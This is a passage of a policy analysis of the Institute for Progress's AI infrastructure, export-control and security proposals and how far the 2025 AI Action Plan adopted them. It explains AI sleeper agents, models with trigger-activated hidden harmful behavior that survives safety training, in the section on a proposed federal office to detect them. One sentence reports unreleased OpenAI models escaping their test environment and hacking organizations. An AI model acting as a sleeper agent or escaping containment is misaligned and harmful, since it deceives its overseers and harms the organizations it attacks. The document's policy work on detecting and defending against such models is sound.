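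The power to reorder deliveries is well established, unlike the power to waive NEPA. The institute admitted that a waiver would break with current practice, since Defense Production Act projects had always gone through NEPA review. To argue that courts would tolerate incomplete reviews, it cited *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about a site where the Navy kept secret whether it stored nuclear weapons. The case is a poor match for a commercial data center whose existence is public.

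The proposal for categorical exclusions was narrower and easier to defend. A company seeking an Energy Department loan for a small nuclear reactor may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, site tests and early orders. The department cannot reimburse these costs until NEPA review is complete, which in practice means waiting for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve the reactor. The institute wanted exclusions for work that barely affects the environment, so that the department could pay out the loan in stages. Since 2023, agencies have been able to adopt each other's exclusions.

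This was part of a wider argument about who should bear the risk of new energy technologies. Technology companies mostly supported them through power purchase agreements, promises to buy electricity at a fixed price once a plant is running. These agreements do not pay for construction or cost overruns. NuScale, the first company to have a small nuclear reactor design approved in the United States, had agreed to sell utilities in Utah 26 percent of a plant's output. When costs rose, it asked them to take 80 percent at a price about 50 percent higher, and they refused. The institute wanted the government to take on some of this risk and technology companies to invest up front, as Amazon did when it put $500 million into the reactor company X-energy.

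In exchange for this help, companies would have to meet strict security standards, including the highest level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. The institute said existing standards were still not enough to stop the most capable attackers. It therefore wanted intelligence agencies to test the data centers' defenses, screen staff and help track shipments of equipment. The institute argued that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't, so the government should make the spending worthwhile.

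That bargain works only if the zones are clearly better than the alternatives. A company that can install its own gas turbines on private land has little reason to accept federal inspectors. The staff screening is also in tension with the institute's work on immigration. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview with Fist and Datta, the host Jordan Schneider objected that American AI labs depend on Chinese nationals, and that FBI checks on every new PhD would ruin the field.

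### Biden's order of January 2025

President Biden signed an order on the same subject on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. The order appears in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The table compares the order with the institute's plan.

| | Special Compute Zones | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Federal land, plus coal, nuclear and geothermal sites | At least three sites each from the Defense and Energy departments, if possible |
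| Timing | 5-gigawatt clusters within five years | Construction from January 2026, full operation by the end of 2027 |
| Coordination | A White House czar | Deadlines for individual departments |
| Environmental review | Exclusions, emergency procedures and security exemptions | One programmatic review, dedicated staff and exclusions |
| Equipment | Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | Forecasts, meetings with suppliers and possible federal purchases of transformers |
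| Energy source | Any, including gas | New clean power, matched to use hour by hour |
| Money | Federal loans and shared risk | Developers pay all costs; agencies check whether existing loans could help |
| Security | Strict existing standards and direct help from intelligence agencies | Standards chosen by NIST, model testing and limits on risky investors |

Both offer access to federal sites in return for security. They differ most on environmental review. Under the order, the Defense Department would study the typical effects of AI data centers once, in a programmatic review, and later reviews of individual sites could build on it. This is slower than an exemption but safer in court. Ben Della Rocca, who led work on the order at the National Security Council, warned in the ChinaTalk interview that a weak legal case invites lawsuits that can stop a project before construction starts.

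The institute criticized the order for lacking a comprehensive plan to speed up permits, for requiring clean energy, and for setting security rules that were too weak. The first criticism is a little harsh, since Biden had ordered agencies to aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. The second is stronger, because the order allowed gas plants only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide, and Fist said companies could not install that technology in time. On security, the order included at least one requirement that the institute's plan lacked, which was that operators let the US AI Safety Institute help assess the risks of models developed at the sites.

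There is no good evidence that the institute shaped the order. Its October report contained the general idea of expedited zones with security conditions, but the institute published its detailed plan three weeks after Biden signed the order. According to the October report, the White House was already discussing AI infrastructure with companies. In the interview, Della Rocca praised the idea of a czar but did not credit the institute with any part of the order. Leasing military and Energy Department land was not a distinctive idea, and Anthropic later proposed it together with a programmatic review.

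The order was vulnerable from the start. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) reported that it used "clean power" a dozen times and that Trump planned to revoke related climate policies. Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, in a new order on data center permits, according to the notes to the US Code at Counsel Stack.

### Emissions, electricity bills and favored buyers

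Environmental critics can object that the plan would lock in gas. Fist expected gas to be obsolete within about ten years and wanted companies to build geothermal plants, small reactors and solar power with batteries alongside gas plants. But a gas plant takes roughly 9 to 17 years to pay for itself. The institute treated this mainly as a risk to investors, who might lose money if something cheaper came along. The danger for the climate is that owners may keep running their gas plants because the construction costs are already sunk. The plan attached security conditions to federal help but set no deadline for replacing gas. Datta argued that companies would use even coal, despite their climate pledges, if they thought it would get them to advanced AI first, so policymakers should make clean power cheaper and faster to build.

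Datta also denied that the aim was to escape environmental rules. He told ChinaTalk that the proposals would streamline procedure and still allow reviews. That is true of the categorical exclusions, which leave pollution laws in force. But the written plan also raised the possibility of overriding state environmental rules and of keeping reviews confidential to make it harder for opponents to sue. The White House soon rescinded the government-wide NEPA regulations that contained some of the plan's shortcuts, although, as Datta pointed out, each agency's own rules remained in effect.

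Another objection is that data centers may raise household electricity bills. When a data center buys the output of an existing power plant, other customers may have to pay for replacement power, an argument that opponents of Amazon's deal at a nuclear plant made in a legal challenge. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, responded to general worries about electricity use by arguing that data centers are not among the three largest drivers of rising global demand, and that consumption matters only if it causes a concrete harm such as higher bills. The global ranking is little reassurance in places like Virginia, where data centers accounted for 24 percent of the main utility's sales in 2024.

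New on-site generation partly answers this objection, because it adds supply. Potter also described an Ohio utility's proposal to make data centers pay for 90 percent of the power they request, whether they use it or not. Biden's order made developers responsible for all costs, including transmission. The institute's plan had no comparable rule. Its priority orders could make matters worse for ordinary customers, because local utilities would have to wait while data centers got transformers first. Who pays became a central question in the grid rules and bills of 2026.

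People who favor free markets have reason to dislike the same power. A priority order lets the president decide who gets turbines without producing more of them, at least at first. Schneider asked what would stop a president from giving every turbine to a friend who builds data centers. Datta replied that the Defense Production Act was due for reauthorization, so Congress could add safeguards, and Della Rocca pointed to the courts. A reader commenting on the interview made a different free-market argument, that regulatory uncertainty was the whole problem and energy startups would get all the capital they needed if they could count on timely permits. The NuScale case is evidence against this, since NuScale already had an approved design and the project failed because of material costs and interest rates.

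In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the plan, Fist conceded that "given enough time, market forces will solve many of these issues". He argued for intervention on the grounds of speed. That argument is much more persuasive to people who think the United States could lose its lead in AI through a delay of a few years than to people who see data centers as one more growing industry.

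## The 2025 AI Action Plan: what the institute proposed and what was adopted

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what a national AI plan should contain. The Institute for Progress replied on March 15 with twelve recommendations, and the White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan* on July 23. Both documents are public, so readers can assess the institute's influence more closely here than in its private briefings.

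### The March submission

In the infrastructure section, IFP mostly repeated the Special Compute Zones plan it had published six weeks earlier, including the czar, the priority orders and the security conditions.

The section on export controls had a newer idea, which was to exempt chips with features that hinder smuggling or misuse. BIS usually widens its restrictions when smuggling gets worse. The institute wanted it to do so with this exemption, which would give chipmakers a commercial reason to build those features. The institute pointed to a 2016 exemption for data that exporters encrypt to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet this standard.

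As a first step, the institute proposed that BIS amend an exception that accompanied the AI Diffusion Rule. The exception let most foreign companies buy up to 1,700 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 without a license, so a smuggler with 60 shell companies could collect about 100,000. The institute wanted a much lower limit in countries known for smuggling, where companies could buy the full 1,700 only if the chips had safeguards such as geolocation. The Diffusion Rule ended two months after the proposal, leaving little of the exception to amend.

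The institute also asked BIS to control the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than the H100 at training models. But a chip that runs a finished model spends much of its time reading from memory, and the H20 can read 4 terabytes a second while the H100 reads 3.35. According to the institute, this made the H20 faster than the H100 at running models, by 20 percent. The institute suggested a limit of 2 terabytes a second for data center chips with built-in high-bandwidth memory, a little above the 1.6 terabytes a second that the best Chinese chip could read.

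BIS needed more money to enforce the controls. One smuggled shipment had been worth almost twice the bureau's enforcement budget. The institute wanted Congress to give BIS the extra $32 million it had requested, or to let it charge fees for some licenses and reward whistleblowers out of the penalties it collects.

On AI security, the institute proposed four large research projects:

- A "grand challenge" in interpretability, on the scale of the Human Genome Project and coordinated through defense agencies.
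- Research on chips and servers that resist physical tampering.
- AI tools for formal verification, which proves mathematically that software does what its specification requires. Engineers had needed five years to verify one small operating-system kernel.
- A pilot data center, run by the Pentagon, that could withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers. No AI training center met that standard at the time.

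The institute also wanted the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, to focus on national security. The safety institute's staff would test American and foreign models, report to national security officials and advise on the technical limits in export controls.

The talent section listed twelve changes to attract and keep foreign AI specialists. They included work permits for the spouses of O-1 visa holders, faster processing for startup founders, and a recruitment program modeled on Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. The institute also wanted AI occupations added to Schedule A, the Labor Department's shortage list. In 2023, it had not highlighted any computing jobs from its own index, so this request rested more on strategy than on labor-market data.

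There was no separate section on data and science. The closest proposals were prizes for open AI models in fields such as drug discovery and materials science, and free hosting of American open models on the National AI Research Resource. The institute admitted it is hard to favor American open models, because users can easily switch to Chinese ones. It therefore wanted the prizes to reward reliability, which might persuade users to stay.

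### What the White House took up

The table compares ten of the institute's proposals with the closest text in the plan. "Partly adopted" means the White House accepted the aim but dropped the mechanism or a main condition.

| The institute's proposal | Closest text in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land and other sites for very large clusters, in return for strict security | "Make Federal lands available for data center construction"; a ban on foreign adversaries' equipment, but no security standards for AI companies | Partly adopted |
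| Categorical exclusions that agencies can share | New exclusions for data centers; "adopt Categorical Exclusions already established by other agencies" | Adopted |
| Prizes and free hosting for American open models | "create a supportive environment for open models"; wider access to the National AI Research Resource | Partly adopted |
| A very large interpretability program through defense agencies | A program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA | Partly adopted |
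| A pilot data center secure against top state hackers | "Create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" | Partly adopted |
| A national security mission for the AI Safety Institute | CAISI to "evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks", and to assess adversaries' models | Adopted |
| Easier export terms for chips with location checks | "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" | Partly adopted |
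| Controls on the H20 and similar chips | None | Absent |
| More money and new enforcement tools for BIS | Cooperation with intelligence agencies and more checks on buyers abroad | Partly adopted |
| Twelve changes to help foreign AI talent | None | Absent |

By this count the White House adopted two of the institute's proposals, partly adopted six and left out two. The count somewhat overstates the institute's success, because listing the infrastructure czar, the priority orders, formal verification and tamper-resistant hardware in separate rows would add four more proposals that the White House left out.

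Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who was the plan's main drafter, explained some of the omissions in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview for the institute's newsletter, Statecraft. Ball wanted actions that agencies could take with the legal powers and budgets they already had. That ruled out more money for BIS, and probably a whistleblower fund, since Congress would have to authorize it.

The plan is silent on immigration, although the institute had addressed its twelve requests to the administration and several of them, such as new O-1 guidance, needed no new law. Just Security called this a critical omission, because about half of PhD-level AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born, but said it was politically unsurprising. When OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, was asked at a July event how the administration planned to recruit the world's best AI talent, he talked mostly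 about electricians and heating and cooling technicians, Lawfare reported. The plan has a section on training such workers, so the White House evidently considered labor shortages and chose not to address them through visas.

The institute proposed easier export terms for chipmakers that adopted location verification. The White House plan left out this incentive and only told officials to explore the technology with industry. Ball said the wording was sincere, because it was unclear whether location checks were feasible and whether they would create a new security weakness.

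Ball also said the plan took no position on which chips China should be able to buy, only that the United States should enforce whatever rules it had. The administration lifted its ban on H20 exports to China that same month, so policy moved in the opposite direction from this proposal. The White House went further than the institute had asked on chipmaking equipment, calling for new controls on the machines' subsystems, which the March submission had not mentioned.

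CAISI is the institute's clearest success on paper. The institute had warned that NIST's testers would drift toward writing general guidelines unless the White House asked for national security work, and the plan contained that request. But the plan also assigned CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship, help write data center standards, support the DARPA program and convene researchers twice a year, and it provided no new money for any of this.

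### The order on data center permits

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order on permits for data centers. Unlike the plan, the order binds federal agencies, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP pointed out.

The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. That is enough for about 75,000 H100 chips, and one-fiftieth of the 5 gigawatts in the institute's plan. The order also covers projects that supply data centers, including power lines, gas pipelines, power plant equipment and chip factories. A project of either kind qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

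- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The $500 million condition matters mainly for suppliers, because a data center over 100 megawatts qualifies without meeting it. The list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but not wind or solar.

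Agencies had ten days to report which of their existing categorical exclusions could help these projects. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, would then coordinate new ones. NEPA does not apply to a loan or grant if the agency has little control over how the recipient uses it. Under the order, agencies presume they have little control whenever federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost.

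This presumption goes further than the exclusions for early, low-impact work that the institute had proposed for reactor loans. Under it, a loan for 49 percent of a project might need no NEPA review. But a court could find that an agency controlled a particular project despite the presumption, and a reactor would still need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

For other permits, the order relies on FAST-41, a federal program that publishes a timetable for each large project's reviews on a public dashboard. Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency to change rules that slow these projects and to identify polluted industrial sites that the projects could reuse. Wildlife agencies would consult once on ten years of common construction work instead of separately for each site.

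The Interior and Energy departments would offer federal sites, and the Defense Department would lease land on military bases. Unlike Biden's order, Trump's set no minimum number of sites and no construction schedule. It revoked Biden's order, ending the clean power requirement and the AI Safety Institute's role in assessing models developed at the sites. Trump told the Commerce Department to find loans, grants and purchase commitments for qualifying projects, which is closer to the institute's view of shared risk than Biden's rule that developers pay all costs.

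The order left out the institute's main condition, since it set no security standards for AI developers. A company could get the faster permits without improving the security of its models.

Ball told Statecraft that this was partly deliberate. He said Tim Fist favored federal land because the government could attach security conditions to the leases. Ball said he was "more okay with" the institute's version than with others, but he worried that the government could write anything it liked into a lease, and he did not think land was the main constraint. He had reduced the emphasis on federal land to about "10%".

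In a note to the interview, the newsletter agreed that private land is plentiful but said a federal site has the advantage of a single authority in charge of approvals. This is a good answer on scarcity, but it doesn't address Ball's worry about leases, because a government that can require cybersecurity in a lease can also require things unrelated to security.

### How to judge influence

A match between a proposal and a policy is stronger evidence of influence if the two share an unusual detail, few other groups asked for the same thing, and the proposal arrived before officials had settled their text. An official's own account is even stronger evidence. Rejected proposals are also useful evidence, because an official who explains a rejection must have known about the idea.

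Comments sent in mid-March had only about six weeks to influence the plan, since Ball said the draft was about 75 percent similar to the final version by late April. He found some comments extremely useful, especially specific ones on power for data centers, but did not say who wrote them. He also said he had done most of the underlying research before he joined the White House. In a *Scaling Laws* interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he advised future officials to arrive with well-developed ideas because they would have almost no time to form new ones. If so, the institute's earlier reports probably mattered more than its submission.

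The best evidence that the institute's ideas were common is its own analysis, *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Its staff used AI to sort all 10,068 public submissions and found 4,784 recommendations from 721 organizations. Common themes included leasing federal land, expanding NEPA exclusions, funding BIS, controlling exports of the H20 and adding geolocation to chips. The analysis does not give the number of groups behind each idea, but it does show that the institute was not the only source.

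A useful comparison is *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Foundation for American Innovation, another technology policy think tank, submitted a day before the institute filed its own proposals. The foundation asked for categorical exclusions, priority orders, a data center czar, controls on the H20, rewards for whistleblowers and about $25 million a year to modernize BIS. It also wanted the AI Safety Institute to test foreign models such as DeepSeek's, and it proposed "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of 5 gigawatts or more.

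The foundation very likely took that name and size from the institute, which had been using both since 2024, so some of the overlap between the two submissions may result from the institute's work. But the White House used neither the name nor the size.

The plan resembles the foundation's proposals in some details and the institute's in others. The foundation proposed a feasibility study on location checks, which is closer to the plan's wording than the institute's conditional export limits are. The foundation also asked Trump to replace Biden's infrastructure order and drop its clean energy rules, while the institute's submission did not mention that order. The institute's text is closer on exclusions, because it proposed that agencies adopt one another's. But Congress had authorized this in 2023, so anyone who followed permitting law could have suggested it.

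The interpretability program had no counterpart in the foundation's section on frontier AI, which dealt with testing and disclosure. But IFP also listed defense funding for more reliable and explainable AI among the common requests, so the program may be less distinctive than this difference suggests.

Several other groups saw their own work in the outcome. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) claimed a contribution to the text on location verification and research priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology was pleased that Trump's orders included issues it had raised (IST, 2025). A researcher writing in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) linked the item on Chinese censorship to CNAS's submission. According to Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, the items on interpretability, CAISI and location verification drew some of the most praise, including from AI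 safety groups.

The body of the plan credits no think tank, but that does not show whether the plan drew on the institute's submission, because the notice in IFP (2025) allowed the government to reuse it without attribution. Staff moves connect the plan more closely to the foundation. Ball was briefly a fellow there before joining the White House and returned in August 2025, MeriTalk reported. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

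The institute had access to Ball. He had played on a trivia team with the host of its newsletter, and the two talked a few weeks after Ball started at the White House. He knew the institute's proposal on federal land well enough to explain what Fist wanted from it. This is good evidence that Ball heard the institute's case, but he largely turned that proposal down. No official has credited the institute for the items the White House did adopt, and other groups had asked for most of them.

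### Progress by August 2026

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence. As of August 27, 2026, agencies had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the center could not verify anything about the other 33. "Completed" can mean that an agency issued a document, so these figures measure activity more than results.

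An expansion by the company QTS in Richmond became the first data center project to enter the FAST-41 permitting program, and a technology campus in Ohio followed. The Wilson Center found no evidence yet that the program had shortened permitting times.

**Federal land.** The Energy Department had identified 16 possible federal sites for data centers in April 2025, three months before the plan, and later selected four for a first round. Its nuclear security agency chose the company Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center and power plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. Nobody had completed a data center under the plan. In September 2025 the department also asked for proposals at its Idaho laboratory and required each one to include a security plan, as Statecraft noted. This requirement resembles the institute's proposed bargain on a small scale, but it is not proof of the institute's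 influence, because Biden's order had also combined federal sites with security rules.

CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. This is close to the job the Institute for Progress had described. The findings were meant to help other agencies buy AI systems and protect infrastructure, but the public record does not show whether agencies use them for this.

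The administration had made no major revision to the Biden-era controls on chipmaking equipment, although the plan called for extending them to subsystems. The Wilson Center did not mention any federal program for location verification, an idea that members of Congress had taken up in the Chip Security Act.

**Science.** The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $400 million network of laboratories that researchers can program and run remotely. This follows the plan's call for automated labs. The Foundation for American Innovation had also proposed such labs, but the institute had not. NSF also created Tech Labs, which will spend up to $1 billion over five years on independent research organizations. The institute compared Tech Labs to its own "X-Labs" framework in its January 2026 newsletter. If X-Labs influenced Tech Labs, it was not through the institute's March submission, which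 did not include the framework.

**Secure data centers.** NIST published a first draft of a document on threats to AI data centers, with some basic recommendations for protecting them. The nuclear security agency opened a cloud service for classified work. Neither is the pilot the institute had asked for, which was a full AI cluster that could withstand the best state hackers.

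## Proposals for AI security research, 2025 to 2026

On August 11, 2025, less than three weeks after the AI Action Plan came out, the institute began publishing *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of 16 short plans for projects it wanted built. Nine of the plans concern science and seven concern security, and most were written by outside specialists. In January 2026 the institute reopened the collection to pitches from anyone.

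### The case for building defenses early

IFP's foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, argued that companies will leave some valuable uses of AI unbuilt, or build them too late. Some of these uses are public goods, such as repairing a free software library, where one company pays the whole cost of work that benefits everyone who uses the library. AI companies also bear only part of the harm when somebody misuses their models, so they have too little reason to prevent it.

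Many AI abilities help both attackers and defenders, so a lot depends on who uses them first. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, is useful to both hackers and the people who maintain the software. This focus on timing extends the founders' 2022 argument that technology is path dependent.

The foreword draws on differential technology development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar case in a 2023 essay favoring defenses that don't need central control. The institute accepted most of this but thought the original idea left out the harm caused by delay. It cited a list of achievable medical technologies, including new malaria and tuberculosis vaccines, that could together save about 3.6 million lives a year.

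IFP also criticized AI safety researchers for paying too little attention to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread widely. It agreed that their field was tiny, with about 2 percent of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year in funding.

Software defenders can adopt new AI tools quickly, but a virus can spread faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine. In biology, the institute therefore supports restrictions, such as screening DNA orders, in addition to faster defense.

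Researchers disagree about how much help software defenders need. CNAS (2025) concluded that neither attackers nor defenders have a fixed advantage and that research spending can shift the balance. Maschmeyer argued in *Deception and Detection* that defenders gain more from AI, because attacks require creative deception and models are bad at it. That argument became weaker in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked several organizations, as IFP recounted. But even if Maschmeyer is right about the technology, a hospital with one system administrator may never use the better tools. The institute's case is strongest on this point, because the problem is a lack of money and staff.

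### The Great Refactor

Programs written in C and C++ manage memory directly, so a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. Such mistakes cause around 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The Rust language prevents most of them because its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that breaks strict memory rules. But rewriting old code by hand is expensive, and many widely used libraries have only a few volunteer maintainers.

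In IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), Herbie Bradley proposed using AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. A focused research organization, a nonprofit with one technical goal and a limited life, would do the work:

1. Staff choose libraries that many programs rely on, that have few maintainers and that come with good tests.
2. AI models translate the code and improve its structure where that makes sense.
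3. Automated tests check that the new version does the same things as the old one, and human experts review the result.
4. Staff help maintainers and major users switch to the new version.

Bradley put the cost at $100 million over five years, with $50–75 million from the government and much of the rest from technology companies. The estimated saving of about $2 billion assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that fixing any vulnerability costs $3,000. The average vulnerability therefore costs $27,000 (0.5 percent of $4.8 million, plus $3,000). If 70 percent of vulnerabilities involve memory, a saving of $2 billion requires the code to contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities in total, or roughly one per thousand lines. The saving is proportional to that number, for which the proposal gives no evidence.

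The budget is also very low for the amount of code, at $1 a line. Wallach (2026), in a keynote at a security conference, quoted an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. AI can explain much of the difference because it makes the translation itself cheap. Bradley expected human review to become the bottleneck. A staff of 50 would have to approve 400,000 lines per person each year, or about 1,600 every working day. Nobody can review security code carefully at that speed, so the plan depends on automated checks that can show two programs behave the same way.

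Engineers at Intel, who built a translation tool for a similar DARPA program, chose a more cautious method. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* recommended getting a safe and correct translation first, since safe code is easier to restructure later. Bradley wanted to translate and restructure at the same time where possible, which makes it harder to tell whether a difference between the versions is an improvement or a bug.

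Memory-safe code can also be attacked in other ways. Bradley's example of a neglected library was Log4j, whose 2021 flaw exposed systems around the world. But Log4j is written in Java, which already protects memory, so translating it into Rust would not by itself have removed the flaw. Bradley acknowledged in a note that the flaw was not a memory problem, and listed social engineering and slow updates among the plan's limits. Safer languages still help. Google's Android team reduced the share of its vulnerabilities that involved memory from 76 percent to 24 percent in six years.

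The institute suggested in the foreword that funders should delay some work and prepare for quick adoption, because a job that is expensive now may soon be cheap if AI gets better at programming every few months. The Great Refactor partly follows this advice, in that it plans little basic research and relies on general models improving. Choosing libraries and winning over maintainers takes time however good the models get, so it makes sense to start with those tasks.

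### Operation Patchlight

Translation would take years, and attackers can use the flaws in existing code now. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) is a plan to use AI to find and fix those flaws before attackers find them. AI companies would give the maintainers of open-source software early, cheap access to each new model. The government and philanthropists would pay security groups to search the most important code for flaws, write fixes and check them.

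The plan would cost $2.4 billion over three years, including $1.4 billion for finding and fixing flaws. That part would start with $100 million for the rest of 2025 and reach $1 billion in 2027. The other $1 billion would go to companies and nonprofits that build AI tools for hospitals, power plants and other critical services. AI companies would also promise these services at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted use for five years. In return, the government could approve their data centers faster, a version of the bargain in the Special Compute Zones plan.

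The main difficulty is getting fixes installed. By the plan's figures, hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. If AI finds flaws faster than hospitals can install fixes, the backlog grows, and each published fix can show attackers what to look for on machines that don't have it yet. *The AI bugpocalypse is here* (Cable, 2026) warned that more discoveries in shared libraries mean more exposure for everyone who relies on them, and recommended memory safety as one of the more lasting defenses. That is an argument for the Great Refactor over Patchlight, at least in the long run.

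Patchlight's funding for new tools is meant to solve this problem. An AI assistant would help a lone administrator install updates and edit any software that an update breaks. This could save a lot of labor, but a hospital would still have to take the equipment out of use to test the change.

AI companies have since built part of what the plan described. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak use advanced models to find and patch flaws before attackers have equally good models, and the US government has a 30-day early access program. These programs somewhat weaken the claim that the market would not act, although they are smaller than what the plan proposed. In August 2026, IFP described Patchlight as a more ambitious version of the two company projects and still wanted a three-year national effort. It estimated that Chinese organizations would have a model with the hacking skills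 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year.

### A federal office for sleeper agents

A "sleeper agent" is an AI model that behaves normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers harmful behavior. A hostile government might plant one by tampering with a model's training, or one could arise by accident. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained such models and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. The danger grows as companies and armed forces give models more important work.

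IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes an AI Security Office, run jointly by the Commerce and Defense departments, with a $250 million pilot. One group would try to compromise leading companies' AI models, and another would develop defenses. The office would have fewer than 200 staff and spend about 80 percent of its money on outside contractors. It would open a branch in Silicon Valley for specialists who won't move to Washington. The proposal is modeled on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 military exercise that exposed weaknesses in government networks and led to the forerunner of US Cyber Command.

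According to the proposal, nobody knows how to detect, prevent or mitigate these attacks. The pilot would be judged by the quality of its studies, exercises and attempted attacks, so it could meet its goals without producing a working defense. It might still be worth paying for if officials learned which models not to trust with sensitive work.

A new office is harder to justify. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, already had a program on this problem, which the proposal described as too small and too distant from the AI companies. A larger budget and a formal agreement with the companies might fix both problems. In August 2026, IFP also recommended making CAISI the government's central hub for AI expertise, but it kept the separate office on its list of promising projects. The pilot alone would cost about three times the annual budget IFP wanted for CAISI.

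Some on the right share the concern. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, said in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that adversaries could probably insert hidden malicious behavior into the most advanced American models.

### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defined the five security levels (SLs) usually used to describe protection against this theft. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop.

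| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the target is a top priority |

SL4 and SL5 therefore differ in both the attacking state's skill and how much effort it is willing to make. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. This is an informed guess, because no company publishes its level. In August 2026 IFP said that no commercial AI data center was close to SL5.

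Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets. They can fill terabytes, so nobody can memorize them, and a large transfer is hard to hide, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. Research ideas are much harder to protect because some can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) noted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Even if an SL5 facility stopped China from copying a finished model, it would not prevent China from learning how to train a similar one.

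Sella Nevo of RAND wrote the Launch Sequence plan on this subject, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo repeated the institute's argument that competition discourages spending on security, and added that a company bears only part of the harm if an adversary sabotages its model. Nevo wanted the government to develop better security for hardware, software, staff and buildings, and to have its best hackers test it by attacking it. A small prototype facility would come before full-scale sites, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

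Under this plan, the government would make SL5 available without requiring anyone to use it. That makes the idea easier for companies to accept, but Nevo's two reasons for underinvestment would still apply once the tools existed, so someone would have to require the security or pay for it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a possible first facility, which would run trained models (inference) but not train new ones. Data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction, would control what enters and leaves, and engineers would prove mathematically that critical parts work as intended. According to IFP, RAND estimated the cost at $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. RAND said builders could start now with existing technology.

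These are small sums next to the $670 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend on computing in 2026. But the facility would have few outside connections, fixed software and very little physical access, so RAND recommended it for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. Researchers could not develop a new model there. The government could move a dangerous model in after training, but by then a spy might already have copied it from the company.

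Some preparation has begun outside government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of over 50 participants, including AI companies and chip suppliers, that is working on a technical roadmap. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It concentrates on work that takes years to plan, such as construction and buying hardware, because a company that postpones those steps cannot catch up quickly in an emergency.

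### What CAISI would cost

Several of these projects need a government body that understands advanced models, and the institute wants CAISI to be that body. The institute's request for at least $84 million a year, up from about $15 million, comes from a May 2026 estimate by two of its researchers, Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis. They estimated the cost of carrying out all the tasks in the AI Action Plan related to AI readiness, which included bringing experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring AI progress and sharing the results.

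The proposed budget was about $84 million for a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per person, so the budget must cover much more than salaries, presumably including computing power and outside contracts. Weinbaum and Tellis compared the total to the price of one F-35A fighter jet, which makes it sound small. The Institute for Progress made a better argument for the spending when it cited the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as proof that federal agencies were unprepared.

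The estimate starts from the White House's task list, so it does not show whether a smaller center that did only the most urgent testing would be better value. However, the amount is not unusual, since the America First Policy Institute recommended $50–100 million a year.

Congress has set aside much less. For fiscal 2026, it provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and up to $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*.

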